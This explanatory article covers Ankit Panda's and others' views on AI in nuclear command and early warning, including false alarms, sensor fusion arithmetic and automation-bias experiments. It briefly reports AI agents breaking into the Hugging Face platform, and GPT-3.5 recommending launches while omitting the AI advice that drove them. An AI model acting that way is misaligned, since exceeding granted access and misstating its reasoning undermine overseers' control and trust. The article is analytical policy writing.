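# Ankit Panda on AI in nuclear command, control, communications and early warning

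## Panda's work on the subject and how nuclear warning reaches a leader

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, procedures and equipment through which the leaders of a nuclear-armed state learn of an attack, decide what to do and send orders to their forces. Early warning is the part of NC3 that detects and assesses missile launches, mainly with satellites and radars. Computers have done some of this work since the early Cold War. The newer question is what happens when machine learning, software that derives its rules from example data instead of having a programmer write them, takes over more of it. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) points out that this question is more pressing because the United States is now modernising its NC3.

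Ankit Panda, a former journalist, works on nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, where he holds the Stanton senior fellowship. His Carnegie profile lists artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons among his current research subjects, along with nuclear strategy, escalation and space security. He wrote *The New Nuclear Age* (Polity, 2025), publishes the newsletter Nukesletter, and hosts *Thinking the Unthinkable*, a podcast from the national-security site War on the Rocks. He also chairs a working group on AI and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) at the Institute for Security and Technology, another think tank.

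His comments on AI in nuclear command are scattered across these outlets. In a short essay on the lessons of the nuclear age, printed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), he calls for, among other things, a wider Personnel Reliability Program, the US scheme for vetting and monitoring people who work with nuclear weapons. In the podcast episode *AI, Nuclear Command and Control, and Competitive Dynamics*, Reiner and Panda (2026) discuss how AI could reshape command in all nine nuclear-armed states. In an earlier episode, *Automating Nuclear Threats in the Age of AI*, Schwartz, Horowitz and Panda (2026) discuss whether automating launch decisions could make nuclear threats more credible. The two guests make that argument, not Panda.

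The thesis of *The New Nuclear Age* (Panda, 2025) is broader than AI. Panda argues that the decade beginning in 2020 opens "a new, more dangerous, and more complex third nuclear age", after the Cold War standoff and the arms reductions that followed it. In his view, new technology, old and new political disputes and the collapse of arms control together make escalation more likely and harder to predict.

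Panda's book is less alarming about AI in launch decisions than its subtitle, *At the Precipice of Armageddon*, suggests. In his review for Engelsberg Ideas, *The wages of a nuclear war*, the historian Christopher Harding reports Panda's view that few experts, inside or outside government, are pushing to bring AI into decisions on nuclear use. The review also mentions simulations in which people under pressure listened more to trusted human confidants than to computers. That result seems at odds with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Panda worries more that AI could make it easier to track an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, because a state that expects to lose its weapons may decide to use them first.

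Panda does not treat that outcome as settled. In an October 2025 talk, summarised in the Institute for Security and Technology's *The New Nuclear Age* (2025), he said AI might help states find mobile forces but might also help them camouflage and conceal such forces. He added that what a technology does may matter less than what governments expect of it. If he is right, a tracking system that works badly could still push a rival that believes it works towards hair-trigger alert.

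Neither Harding nor Bell (2026), in a review of *The New Nuclear Age*, reports any view from the book on machine learning inside the warning satellites and radars. Panda has since turned to agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software. Panda (2026), in *‘Self-Healing’ Nuclear Command and Control Systems and AI Agents*, says he has updated his thinking about AI risk over roughly the past year. He dates the change from Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 to the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026. The newsletter post concerns uses of agents in nuclear operations that he calls "tempting, but dangerous". Two months earlier, Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, had written that existing AI systems had already crossed important capability thresholds. The book predates all this, so the calm view he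 takes of launch decisions there is a poor guide to his current view of AI in nuclear operations.

Bell also questions how new the new nuclear age is. American efforts to threaten an adversary's nuclear forces go back to the early Cold War, and Panda describes offensive cyber operations as "old wine in a new bottle". The same doubt applies to NC3, because the American system for getting a warning from sensors to the president and its tight deadline both date from the Cold War, long before anyone proposed adding machine learning.

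### From launch to order

The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) cites an estimate that the US system comprises more than 200 individual systems on the ground, in the air and in space. They must deliver an authorised order and also prevent an unauthorised or accidental launch, two requirements that are in tension.

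Infrared satellites first detect the heat from a rising missile's plume and, as an article in War on the Rocks explains, track the missile while its engines burn. Once the engines cut out, the satellites have much less to detect. Forward-deployed radars then pick up the missile as it comes over the horizon and track it independently. Infrared and radar work on different physical principles, so whatever causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. Confirming an attack with both is called dual phenomenology, and its main use is to catch false alarms.

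Officers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, then compare the satellite and radar data and interpret them in light of current intelligence. The same handful of tracks means something different in a quiet week than in the middle of a war with Russia. NORAD sends its assessment, rather than the raw data, up the military and political chain. According to the War on the Rocks article, this keeps senior decision-makers from being overwhelmed with information. But it also means that a president receives a conclusion and has almost no time to examine the evidence behind it.

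If the assessment is serious enough, a secure conference connects the president with military commanders and other advisers. An aide stays nearby with the "football", a bag that holds the strike options. The president can choose one without anyone else's agreement, and Panda writes that this often shocks people. To give the order, the president reads out a code from the "biscuit", a laminated card. The code proves only who is speaking, not whether the order is wise or the warning true. A military command centre then encodes the order in a short message and sends it over several separate channels to missile crews, submarines and bombers. The crews check the message against codes they already hold, then launch.

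A missile's flight time limits how long a leader has to respond. A missile from a Russian silo needs about half an hour to reach the continental United States, and one from a submarine close to the coast may need less than half that. After a Russian launch, detection and verification might leave the president just 15 minutes to respond, according to the Engelsberg Ideas review of Panda's book.

The president cannot spend all of those 15 minutes deciding. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who spent much of his career criticising this timetable, wrote in Politico in 2016 that about five minutes may pass between a president's decision and land-based missiles leaving their silos. That leaves about ten for the briefing, the questions and the choice. This period, from a credible warning to the moment when a choice must be made, is the leader's decision time. An attack from nearby submarines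 shortens it further, and Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six minutes to decide. These figures are all approximate, and the Pentagon does not publish exact ones.

The deadline exists mainly because the silos' positions are known and an incoming strike could destroy the missiles inside. Submarines at sea can launch later, so a president who is content to retaliate with them is under far less pressure, though the attack may kill the president or cut the links that carry the order.

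The sequence differs in other nuclear states. Russia has its own warning satellites and radars and a similar deadline, while Britain and France rely on submarines that can survive a first strike. India and Pakistan are neighbours, so a missile from one would reach the other within minutes, and neither has a warning network on the American scale.

### Where machine learning could enter

"AI in NC3" can mean at least three sorts of software, and they go wrong in different ways.

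Rule-based automation takes a set step when conditions written by a programmer are met. The famous nuclear example is the Soviet system Perimeter, or Dead Hand, an automatic retaliation scheme that Andersen uses as a warning in *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*. In the usual account, Perimeter would send launch orders if its sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership had been lost. Such software fails when an event the programmer never imagined meets the conditions, though an engineer can afterwards find the line of code that was wrong.

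Machine learning has no such line. A classifier trained on thousands of missile plumes may do very well on launches that resemble them and badly on one that does not, with no outward sign of the difference. Nobody has a recording of a real nuclear missile attack, so developers have to rely on test launches, space launches and simulations. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes some of the risks as inherent in machine learning. Better engineering would presumably reduce those risks but not remove them.

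Large language models, the kind of machine learning behind chatbots, learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions and draft prose. Their characteristic error is a fluent but false statement, whose tone gives a hurried reader no sign that it is wrong. An agent built on such a model may also take a wrong action, such as changing a setting or rerouting a message, before anyone has read anything.

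In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 60 people from government, industry and research, who sorted the possible uses of AI in nuclear systems into eight groups. Panda wrote his essay as preparatory reading for the meeting, but the participants, not Panda, drew up the list. The table places the uses relevant to the warning chain on the timeline of a half-hour attack, with the minutes calculated from the figures above.

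| Step | Minutes left before impact | What machine learning could do |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | Nearly 30 | Signal processing: pick missile plumes out of background heat |
| Radars confirm, NORAD assesses | Falling to about 15 | Sensor fusion: combine data from several sensors into one picture; estimate what is coming and where it will land |
| Conference and decision | From about 15 to 5 | Decision support: summarise, forecast or recommend while a human keeps the decision; draft and compare strike options |
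| Order, authentication, transmission | The last 5 | Route messages and find new paths around broken links |
| Upkeep of the whole system | No clock | Monitor equipment and predict failures |

The remaining groups cover weapons research, the training and supply of forces, and "force direction". Force direction ranges from sturdier communications to fully automated launch authority, which would abolish the human in the loop, the rule that a person must take part in a decision before a system acts on it. Participants thought research uses might carry less risk and that support for decisions could carry extreme risk. Message routing, a seemingly more mundane use, is close to the subject of Panda's November post, self-healing networks, which find and repair their own faults. An agent doing the repairs would be working on the links that carry launch orders.

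It is hard to establish how much of this is already running. Agahi describes existing early-warning systems as semi-automated in detecting and tracking possible launches. The Federation of American Scientists report goes further, treating AI as already present in parts of NC3, but does not name those parts. The notes to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with the former White House arms-control official Pranay Vaddi, describe AI as "starting to creep into" command and warning systems.

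These statements may mean different things by "AI". Mishra and Reiner (2025) wrote a technical primer, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, on what counts as novel AI in this setting. If the term includes decades-old tracking software, AI has been in NC3 for a long time. The claim is much more interesting if only machine learning counts, but there is much less public evidence for it. None of these accounts identifies a large language model deployed in the American warning chain.

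Outside the United States, the documented uses of AI tend to be further removed from the launch decision. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, finds signs of AI in the manufacture of India's nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi missiles. It also lists threat-pattern evaluation and language models among India's capabilities. These are closer to warning work, but India may not have integrated them into nuclear command.

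According to the War on the Rocks article, machine learning would bring only incremental gains in speed and quality because the American warning system is already so advanced. That seems right for the sensors, since computers already process the data quickly and no software can make a missile come over a radar's horizon any sooner. Most of the remaining minutes go to people assessing, briefing and choosing, so any large time savings would have to come from those steps, where the Washington participants saw the greatest danger.

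## Machine learning in early warning: sensor fusion, false alarms and decision time

A warning system can miss a real attack or report one that is not happening. Reducing one error usually increases the other, since a sensor set to react to fainter heat also reacts to more glare and forest fires. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, finds this trade-off in a 2011 manual of US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces. According to the manual, the rate of mistaken reports can be adjusted, but the potential for them "can never be eliminated". Newer procedures may have replaced the manual, but none could remove that potential.

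The balance between speed and false alarms depends on the kind of missile. Troops within reach of short-range missiles have so little time that their commanders want the fastest possible warning and accept more false alarms, which send troops to the shelters unnecessarily. Warning of an attack on North America has to be unambiguous, because a mistake could lead to a nuclear launch. Yet both kinds of warning come from the same infrared satellites and ground stations, and Hayes notes that bad data in these systems could affect both. A software update meant to warn troops faster might therefore cause more false alarms in nuclear warning.

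### From raw signal to report

Sensor fusion, the merging of data from different sensors, comes fairly late in the process. An infrared satellite first collects a stream of brightness readings, nearly all of them from background sources such as sunlit cloud, fires and the aurora. Conventional software uses fixed thresholds to search these readings for a spot that brightens and moves like a rocket plume. A machine-learning program could learn the normal background for a given region and season, and so detect a fainter plume, or the same plume a few seconds sooner. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, the Institute for Security and Technology's primer, see potential here for separating normal activity from threats more quickly. Agahi adds that AI could flag readings that point to a broken sensor. That would be useful because equipment faults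 have caused false alarms. In June 1980, a single faulty computer chip made American warning displays show nonexistent missiles.

At this stage, the software can fail on anything missing from its training data, such as an unusual sun angle or a new missile fuel. It can either raise a false alarm or miss a real launch, since software that has learned to ignore a bright patch of cloud may also ignore a launch in front of it.

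The next task is to decide whether the bright spot is a missile, a space launch or a jet on afterburner. In 2024, according to Agahi, Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. The aim was to reduce false tracks. Software could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles.

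The shortage of real attack data harms classification most. Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that machine learning needs large amounts of data, and that people can recognise a bad output only if they have ground truth to test it against. Test launches supply real plumes, but mostly from single missiles, at known sites, without jamming. A mass attack with decoys exists only in simulations, and a classifier trained on simulations learns their designers' assumptions. Quiet days provide plenty of data on false alarms, but engineers would struggle to confirm a false-alarm rate of one day in 10,000 by observation, because 10,000 days is 27 years and they would have to leave the software unchanged throughout.

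Once a radar picks up an object, software has to work out whether it is the one the satellites saw. It uses the missile's position and speed when the engines cut out to predict the patch of sky where the missile should appear, then checks whether the radar's object is there. This is easy for one missile, but a hundred missiles shedding decoys and spent stages produce a great many possible pairings, and a wrong one can make the software report a missile that doesn't exist or count two missiles as one. Machine learning might sort through the pairings faster and, as Saltini and colleagues suggest, help tell real warheads from decoys. But if the software accepts loose matches, a passing satellite or a piece of debris could appear to confirm a false infrared track.

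Two infrared satellites can also check each other by viewing the same plume from different angles, which gives its position in three dimensions. The 2011 manual calls this stereo coverage. Stereo coverage helps against a glint visible from only one angle, but not against a harmless source of real heat or a fault in software that processes both satellites' data, so it cannot replace radar.

All this assumes that nobody is trying to fool the system. Researchers have long been able to make image classifiers misread pictures through changes a person would hardly notice. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, counts the "inherent vulnerabilities" of AI proposed for early warning among the new nuclear risks. Erin Dumbacher, in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025), treats spoofing as a reason to keep humans in control of warning. An enemy would find it hard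 to fake a rocket's heat and a matching radar echo at the same moment, but may well find it easier to slip false data into the fusion system that receives both.

The matching typically produces a score, such as 0.97. That score would mean a 97% chance of attack only if about 97% of past events with that score had been real attacks, and there are no past attacks to count. Neural networks, the usual form of machine learning for such work, can also give high scores to inputs unlike anything in their training data.

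The score may also cover less than the officer has to decide. In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a large rocket rising off Norway, and the alert went to President Yeltsin. The rocket carried instruments to study the northern lights, but Norway's advance notice had not reached the radar crews. A flawless missile detector would not have helped them much, because the rocket was real. Agahi argues that telling a launch from a threat takes political and military context that an AI system may lack.

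Finally, someone has to report the warning. In the American system, according to Saltini and colleagues, officials in a command centre cross-check an alert once two independent sensor systems agree. For warnings to troops, the 2011 manual also requires an operator to take two separate actions before releasing a missile report. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce that to one. This saves seconds, but at a time when a false report would do the most harm.

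Fusion software could spare the officer much of the work of reconciling what different consoles show. Hayes describes "walkers", who probably go from console to console to do this, and sees them as a forerunner of AI support. The danger is that the officer would see the reconciled answer but not the disagreements behind it.

### What Panda and others expect

Panda does not appear to have set out a public view on machine learning in missile warning. His essay for the Federation of American Scientists discusses neither warning sensors nor false alarms, but two passages deal with related problems. In one, he argues that the Cuban Missile Crisis and other dangerous moments owed less to the bomb itself than to misperception, psychology, poor communication and organisational failings. He therefore wants attention to safety culture as well as to technical safeguards. In the other, he recalls that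 American aircraft collected radioactive traces after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, yet analysts kept disagreeing about whether a bomb or an accident had produced them. Panda uses the episode to show how hard it may be to recognise a breakthrough in AI, but it is also a case in which good sensor data did not settle what had happened.

Austin Long of MIT, who once worked on strategic stability for the Pentagon's Joint Staff, argues in the companion essay that the risk of an AI false alarm is "likely modest" compared with that of the present semi-automated system. He writes that AI could speed up assessment by combining live sensor data with records of earlier launches, and perhaps with intelligence on how ready an adversary's forces are. Long is right to compare AI with today's system, which has produced false alarms without machine learning. But he gives no figures, and the shortage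 of test data would make them hard to produce.

Others share Panda's view. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, list improved warning confidence first among the opportunities that commercial technology offers nuclear security. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, thinks AI in early warning could help prevent escalation if people understand the risks better. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp made a similar case in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024). The most ambitious version of the argument, also in War on the Rocks, is that an algorithm might find compelling evidence that an alert is false and so recommend restraint. An officer who suspected a false alarm could then report that evidence rather than only a hunch.

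Lin offers a counterexample from November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into a live American warning computer and the screens showed a realistic Soviet attack. Lin thinks an AI integrating all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, because a good training tape contains the same data that a real attack would produce. Catching the error required information from outside that data, and officers got it by checking with the radar and satellite sites, which had detected nothing.

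A fusion system connected directly to those sites might also have detected their silence, so Lin's conclusion depends on where the false data enter. If they enter before the AI, they corrupt its output and mislead everyone who relies on it. The Arms Control Association's *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* argues more generally that AI's technical flaws could create new warning problems or revive old ones.

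None of this seems imminent. Scharre and Depp (2026) say in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI for nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. But work on related problems continues. According to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

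### The false alarm of September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet satellite warning centre south of Moscow when the computer showed one missile launch from the United States, then four more, at its highest level of confidence. Petrov telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. He was right. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, the Oko warning satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as a missile in flight.

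The designers had chosen orbits from which the satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. That night the sun, the clouds and a satellite lined up in a way they had not allowed for. A machine-learning filter might have recognised the glint if its training data had included that alignment, but otherwise it would probably have done no better than the Soviet program.

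Petrov later gave several reasons for his doubt. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles when the United States had more than a thousand. The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches, though this was weak evidence because real missiles would still have been below the horizon at that point. But according to The Washington Times (2024), he told Time magazine in 2015 that he had reported a false alarm without knowing whether it was one, and that he had not wanted to be the person who triggered a nuclear holocaust.

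Suppose Petrov had received a single fused score. The radars could have contributed nothing in the first minutes, so the score would have depended almost entirely on the satellites, and it would have been high. Unless the display broke the score down by sensor, he could not have known that it came from only one kind. He might also not have seen that the satellites had reported only five missiles, which was the strangest thing about the apparent attack. Fusion itself is less of a problem than a display that hides reasons to doubt the warning. A better display would show which sensors had produced the warning, how many missiles they had reported, and when radar should be able to confirm the attack.

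### How much is an alarm worth?

Arithmetic supports Petrov's instinct that the alarm was probably false. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates of any real system.

Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is 1 in 1,000,000. A sensor detects 99.9% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. Over a million days, about 2,700 years, there will be on average one attack, which the sensor almost certainly catches, and 100 false alarms. When the alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is therefore about 1 in 101, or 1%. In general:

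chance that an alarm is real = real alarms ÷ (real alarms + false alarms)

The sensor is excellent by ordinary standards, but attacks are so rare that false alarms swamp the real one.

| Source of the alarm (illustrative) | False alarms in a million days | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 100 | about 1% |
| One sensor with ten times fewer false alarms | 10 | about 9% |
| Two independent sensors that agree | 0.01 | about 99% |
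| Two sensors with a shared model that repeats 1 in 100 false alarms | 1 | about 50% |
| The same pair, with ten times fewer false alarms from each sensor | 0.1 | about 91% |

Making one sensor ten times better raises the figure only to 9%. Adding a second, independent sensor helps far more, because both will raise a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days (1 in 10,000 multiplied by 1 in 10,000). This is the argument for dual phenomenology, and it explains why an old radar can be worth more than an advanced new satellite.

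The gain depends on the sensors' errors being independent. Suppose one machine-learning model now processes the data from both sensors, and this causes the second to repeat just 1 in 100 of the first one's false alarms. A double false alarm then occurs about once in a million days, as often as a real attack, so a confirmed warning has only about a 50% chance of being real.

In the last row of the table, the model also makes each sensor ten times more accurate. A developer could truthfully advertise that improvement, yet a confirmed warning would still deserve less trust than one from the two less accurate, independent sensors. To deserve equal trust, the model could repeat no more than 1 in 1,000 of the first sensor's false alarms, a rate too low to measure by waiting for repeats to occur.

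Dual phenomenology therefore requires independent software as well as sensors that rely on different physics. A satellite and a radar can make the same errors if their classifiers were trained on the same data, if one program cleans up both signals, or if a satellite track makes the radar software more likely to report a match. Building the classifiers separately would help, as would showing the officer each sensor's result before any fused score.

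Requiring two sensors to agree lowers detection only from 99.9% to 99.8% in the example, but an enemy who blinds the radars could prevent confirmation altogether. Coverage has gaps even in peacetime. Hayes reports that the 2011 manual rates a sensor system "green" when it covers at least 75% of the area from which a threat might come.

In a crisis, if officers think the chance of attack that day is 1 in 1,000, the same single alarm that was 1% likely to be real becomes about 91% likely to be real. Long's proposal to add data on enemy readiness would work in roughly this way. Using intelligence like this is reasonable, but it makes the intelligence as important as the sensors.

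A case from the spring of 2026, outside early warning, suggests how that could go wrong. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) relates CNN's account of an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a large language model to write an intelligence report. The report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. If a report like that raised the presumed chance of attack, an ordinary sensor glitch a few hours later would look far more like a real attack.

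### Minutes gained and minutes spent

If better software shortened detection and assessment by two minutes, a president with about 15 minutes to respond could in principle have 17. The president could use the extra time to call Moscow or wait for data from one more radar. Identifying a false alarm quickly would be even better, because it would remove the need for a decision.

But the president may never get those two minutes, because staff could use them to prepare more strike options, or commanders could come to expect an earlier answer. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", while keeping AI subordinate to human authority. Accelerating a decision is a different aim from giving someone longer to make it. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With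 Nuclear Weapons* quotes Cotton alongside the retired general John Shanahan, who thinks the risks of much faster nuclear decisions, or of less human involvement in launches, probably outweigh the benefits.

A state that sees its adversary speed up may fear that it will be too slow to respond, and shorten its own procedures. Neither side then gains any time from its better computers, and both have less slack for correcting a mistake. If Panda is right about the power of expectations, this could happen even when the software falls short. He discusses the broader worry with Philip Reiner on a podcast, and the episode notes describe it as AI racing ahead of "a nuclear culture built on caution".

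At the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable in February 2026, an unnamed panelist argued that a delay in responding can itself help de-escalation, because diplomacy and other human channels let governments move more slowly and with more restraint. Speed was the participants' most consistent worry. They accepted that AI might improve warning, but feared that faster systems would leave less time to judge, communicate and correct errors. The argument for delay is strongest in a crisis that builds over days. Once missiles appear to be in the air, a few minutes' delay gives diplomats little time to act, though it may be long enough for radar to show that there are no missiles.

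Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warns that the pressure to respond while under attack could lead a president either to miss a real attack or to answer a false one with nuclear weapons. He proposes an option to respond later, which would relax the deadline and also allow time for better evidence. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes how satellite sensors can detect the flash at the end of an infrared track and so establish that a nuclear weapon has exploded, where, and with what yield. No missile classifier can offer that certainty. However, a country that waits for this evidence must absorb the first explosion and still be able to respond. If it can, it gains far more time than faster software could save.

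## Decision support and misplaced trust in machine advice

Decision support leaves the choice to a human, but it can narrow that choice beforehand. Suppose an officer asks a language model to condense 200 intelligence reports into one page for the president's conference. The model has to leave most of them out, perhaps including the one that would have explained the situation. It may also shorten "two of five sources suggest preparations for an attack" to "sources suggest preparations for an attack". If the officer also asks for options, the page may list three kinds of strike and omit the option of waiting. The model's prose sounds equally confident throughout, whereas a nervous human briefer would let some doubt show.

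How information is presented sways opinion on nuclear use even without AI. In survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) found that opponents of nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as projected American troop deaths rose. An AI forecast of casualties could therefore influence a decision even if nobody asked the AI whether to strike.

In conventional war, software already does much of the selecting. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which helps find targets in sensor data. With it, twenty people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. The smaller staff means that far fewer people have seen the raw data and might notice what the software left out.

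### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, such as when an officer passes on a false attack warning because it was on the screen. An error of omission is failing to act because no alert came, such as when an officer ignores strange radar echoes that the software did not flag.

Errors of commission have already killed people. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence crews in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft that their system had misidentified as missiles. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that humans had the final say both times. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot crews.

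The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overruled it. In nuclear warning, the equivalent would be an officer who ignores software that has correctly identified a false alarm.

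### An experiment modelled on Petrov's choice

An undergraduate thesis tested automation bias by putting 113 people in a position much like Petrov's. Each participant faced five imagined crises between the United States and North Korea. They had a minute and 45 seconds per crisis to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch, and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment presented as the output of a language model trained on military data, though the researcher controlled its content.

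After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. One group received sound assessments every time. Another saw the software make one glaring mistake by rating a quiet situation as highly dangerous. In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the software put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a strike.

Of the participants whose software had never failed, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those without software and 9.1% of those who had seen it fail. The software's assessment drew only on the 25 indicators that participants could read themselves, so it added no new evidence. But it gave them a reason to doubt their own reading, which was apparently enough to make some of them launch under time pressure.

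The groups were small. Those percentages represent about 11, 3 and 4 people, so the result would have changed if a few participants had decided differently. About two-thirds of the participants reported no significant expertise, and the main finding depends on a single crisis. No group received the same bad advice from a human expert. People might have followed a respected colonel just as readily, in which case the problem is trust in confident advice, whatever its source.

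Seeing one failure was enough to bring the launch rate back to that of people without AI, which suggests that training should include failures. Remembering that lesson over a career may be harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate, and a warning system can be accurate every day for a decade simply because nobody attacks.

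The thesis also reports results from running the survey on two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without advice, neither launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from software that had never failed, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of its ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Five of GPT-3.5's nine explanations did not mention the AI assessment and attributed the launch to the indicators, though it had never launched on the indicators alone. Both models are now very old, but anyone who plans to have one AI check another should make sure the checker does not see the other's conclusion first.

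### Newer tests on military people

Newer experiments with soldiers and cadets are more reassuring. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young people with some university education. The second group came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly by looking at its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which could be wrong, and participants could change their answer.

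Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages are of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated chance of about 8% of following it, and the public about 18%. Both groups rejected correct AI advice far more often, in about 45% of trials.

Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. That is sensible if the description is accurate. But nobody can test a nuclear warning system against real attacks, so describing one that way would claim more than anyone could know. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, which matter if software misses a launch.

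In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky tested a replica of a real AI targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information closed the gap. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is a single study. The lower approval rate shows that participants were wary of the software, but not that they could catch its mistakes.

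These results may differ from the thesis because of who took part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed earlier experiments and found that the four that found no automation bias had all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Three others that tested experts on realistic tasks found only weak effects. The Australian Army Research Centre found that people making simulated decisions about lethal force did not always take an AI's output into account. These findings suggest that trained officers would do better than survey volunteers, although nobody has professional experience of deciding whether to respond to a nuclear attack.

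### AI that leaders do not know about

Lieutenant General Shanahan, who once ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, worries most about AI influencing people in the nuclear chain who have not chosen to consult it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) sees no evidence that any nuclear state plans to put AI directly into NC3 or formal nuclear decisions. He considers its use almost certain in neighbouring systems, including intelligence sensors, conventional weapons and planning software. Those systems inform leaders' view of a situation, and AI could give leaders false confidence in that view without their knowing that it played any part.

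Errors can also build on one another. Suppose an image program mislabels a fuel truck as a missile launcher. A language model then includes the launcher in a summary of Russian activity, and an analyst cites the summary in a warning assessment. The president may then hear of three reports that agree, although all three depend on the same mislabeled image.

Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would work only if everyone who handled the material kept track of where AI was used, and he concedes that AI-generated material can enter planning without attribution. He gives no example of AI distorting a nuclear decision, although the false report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026 went wrong in much the way he fears.

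*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that political leaders would neither hand a nuclear decision to a machine nor follow its advice against their own judgment, because they are too confident in themselves and voters would punish them for doing so. It argues that authoritarian rulers are even less inclined to share power. The commentary cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. It adds that armies want AI to find moving targets quickly, while most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance.

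This is a good argument against the idea that a president would obey a chatbot, though it may not hold everywhere. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The argument also does not answer Shanahan's point, because a president who trusts only their own judgment still has to rely on a briefing. According to the commentary itself, AI-generated deception has already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and leaders under time pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. A hastily drafted list of options would therefore have considerable influence on their decisions.

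The experiments cannot settle the dispute because they told participants when advice came from an AI, and people can only be wary of software if they know it is being used. In the Israeli study, participants trusted human officers more, so an AI's conclusion might gain credibility when an officer presents it as their own. The simulations described in Harding's review of Panda's book have the same limitation. People under pressure preferred human confidants to computers, but a confidant may have got the facts from a computer.

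### Payne's simulated crises

Panda does not appear to have published a view on automation bias, but he and Andrew Reddie, a wargaming specialist at Berkeley, have written about how language models behave in the role of national leaders rather than advisers. Their article responds to *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. In the study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers, in 21 games totaling 329 turns.

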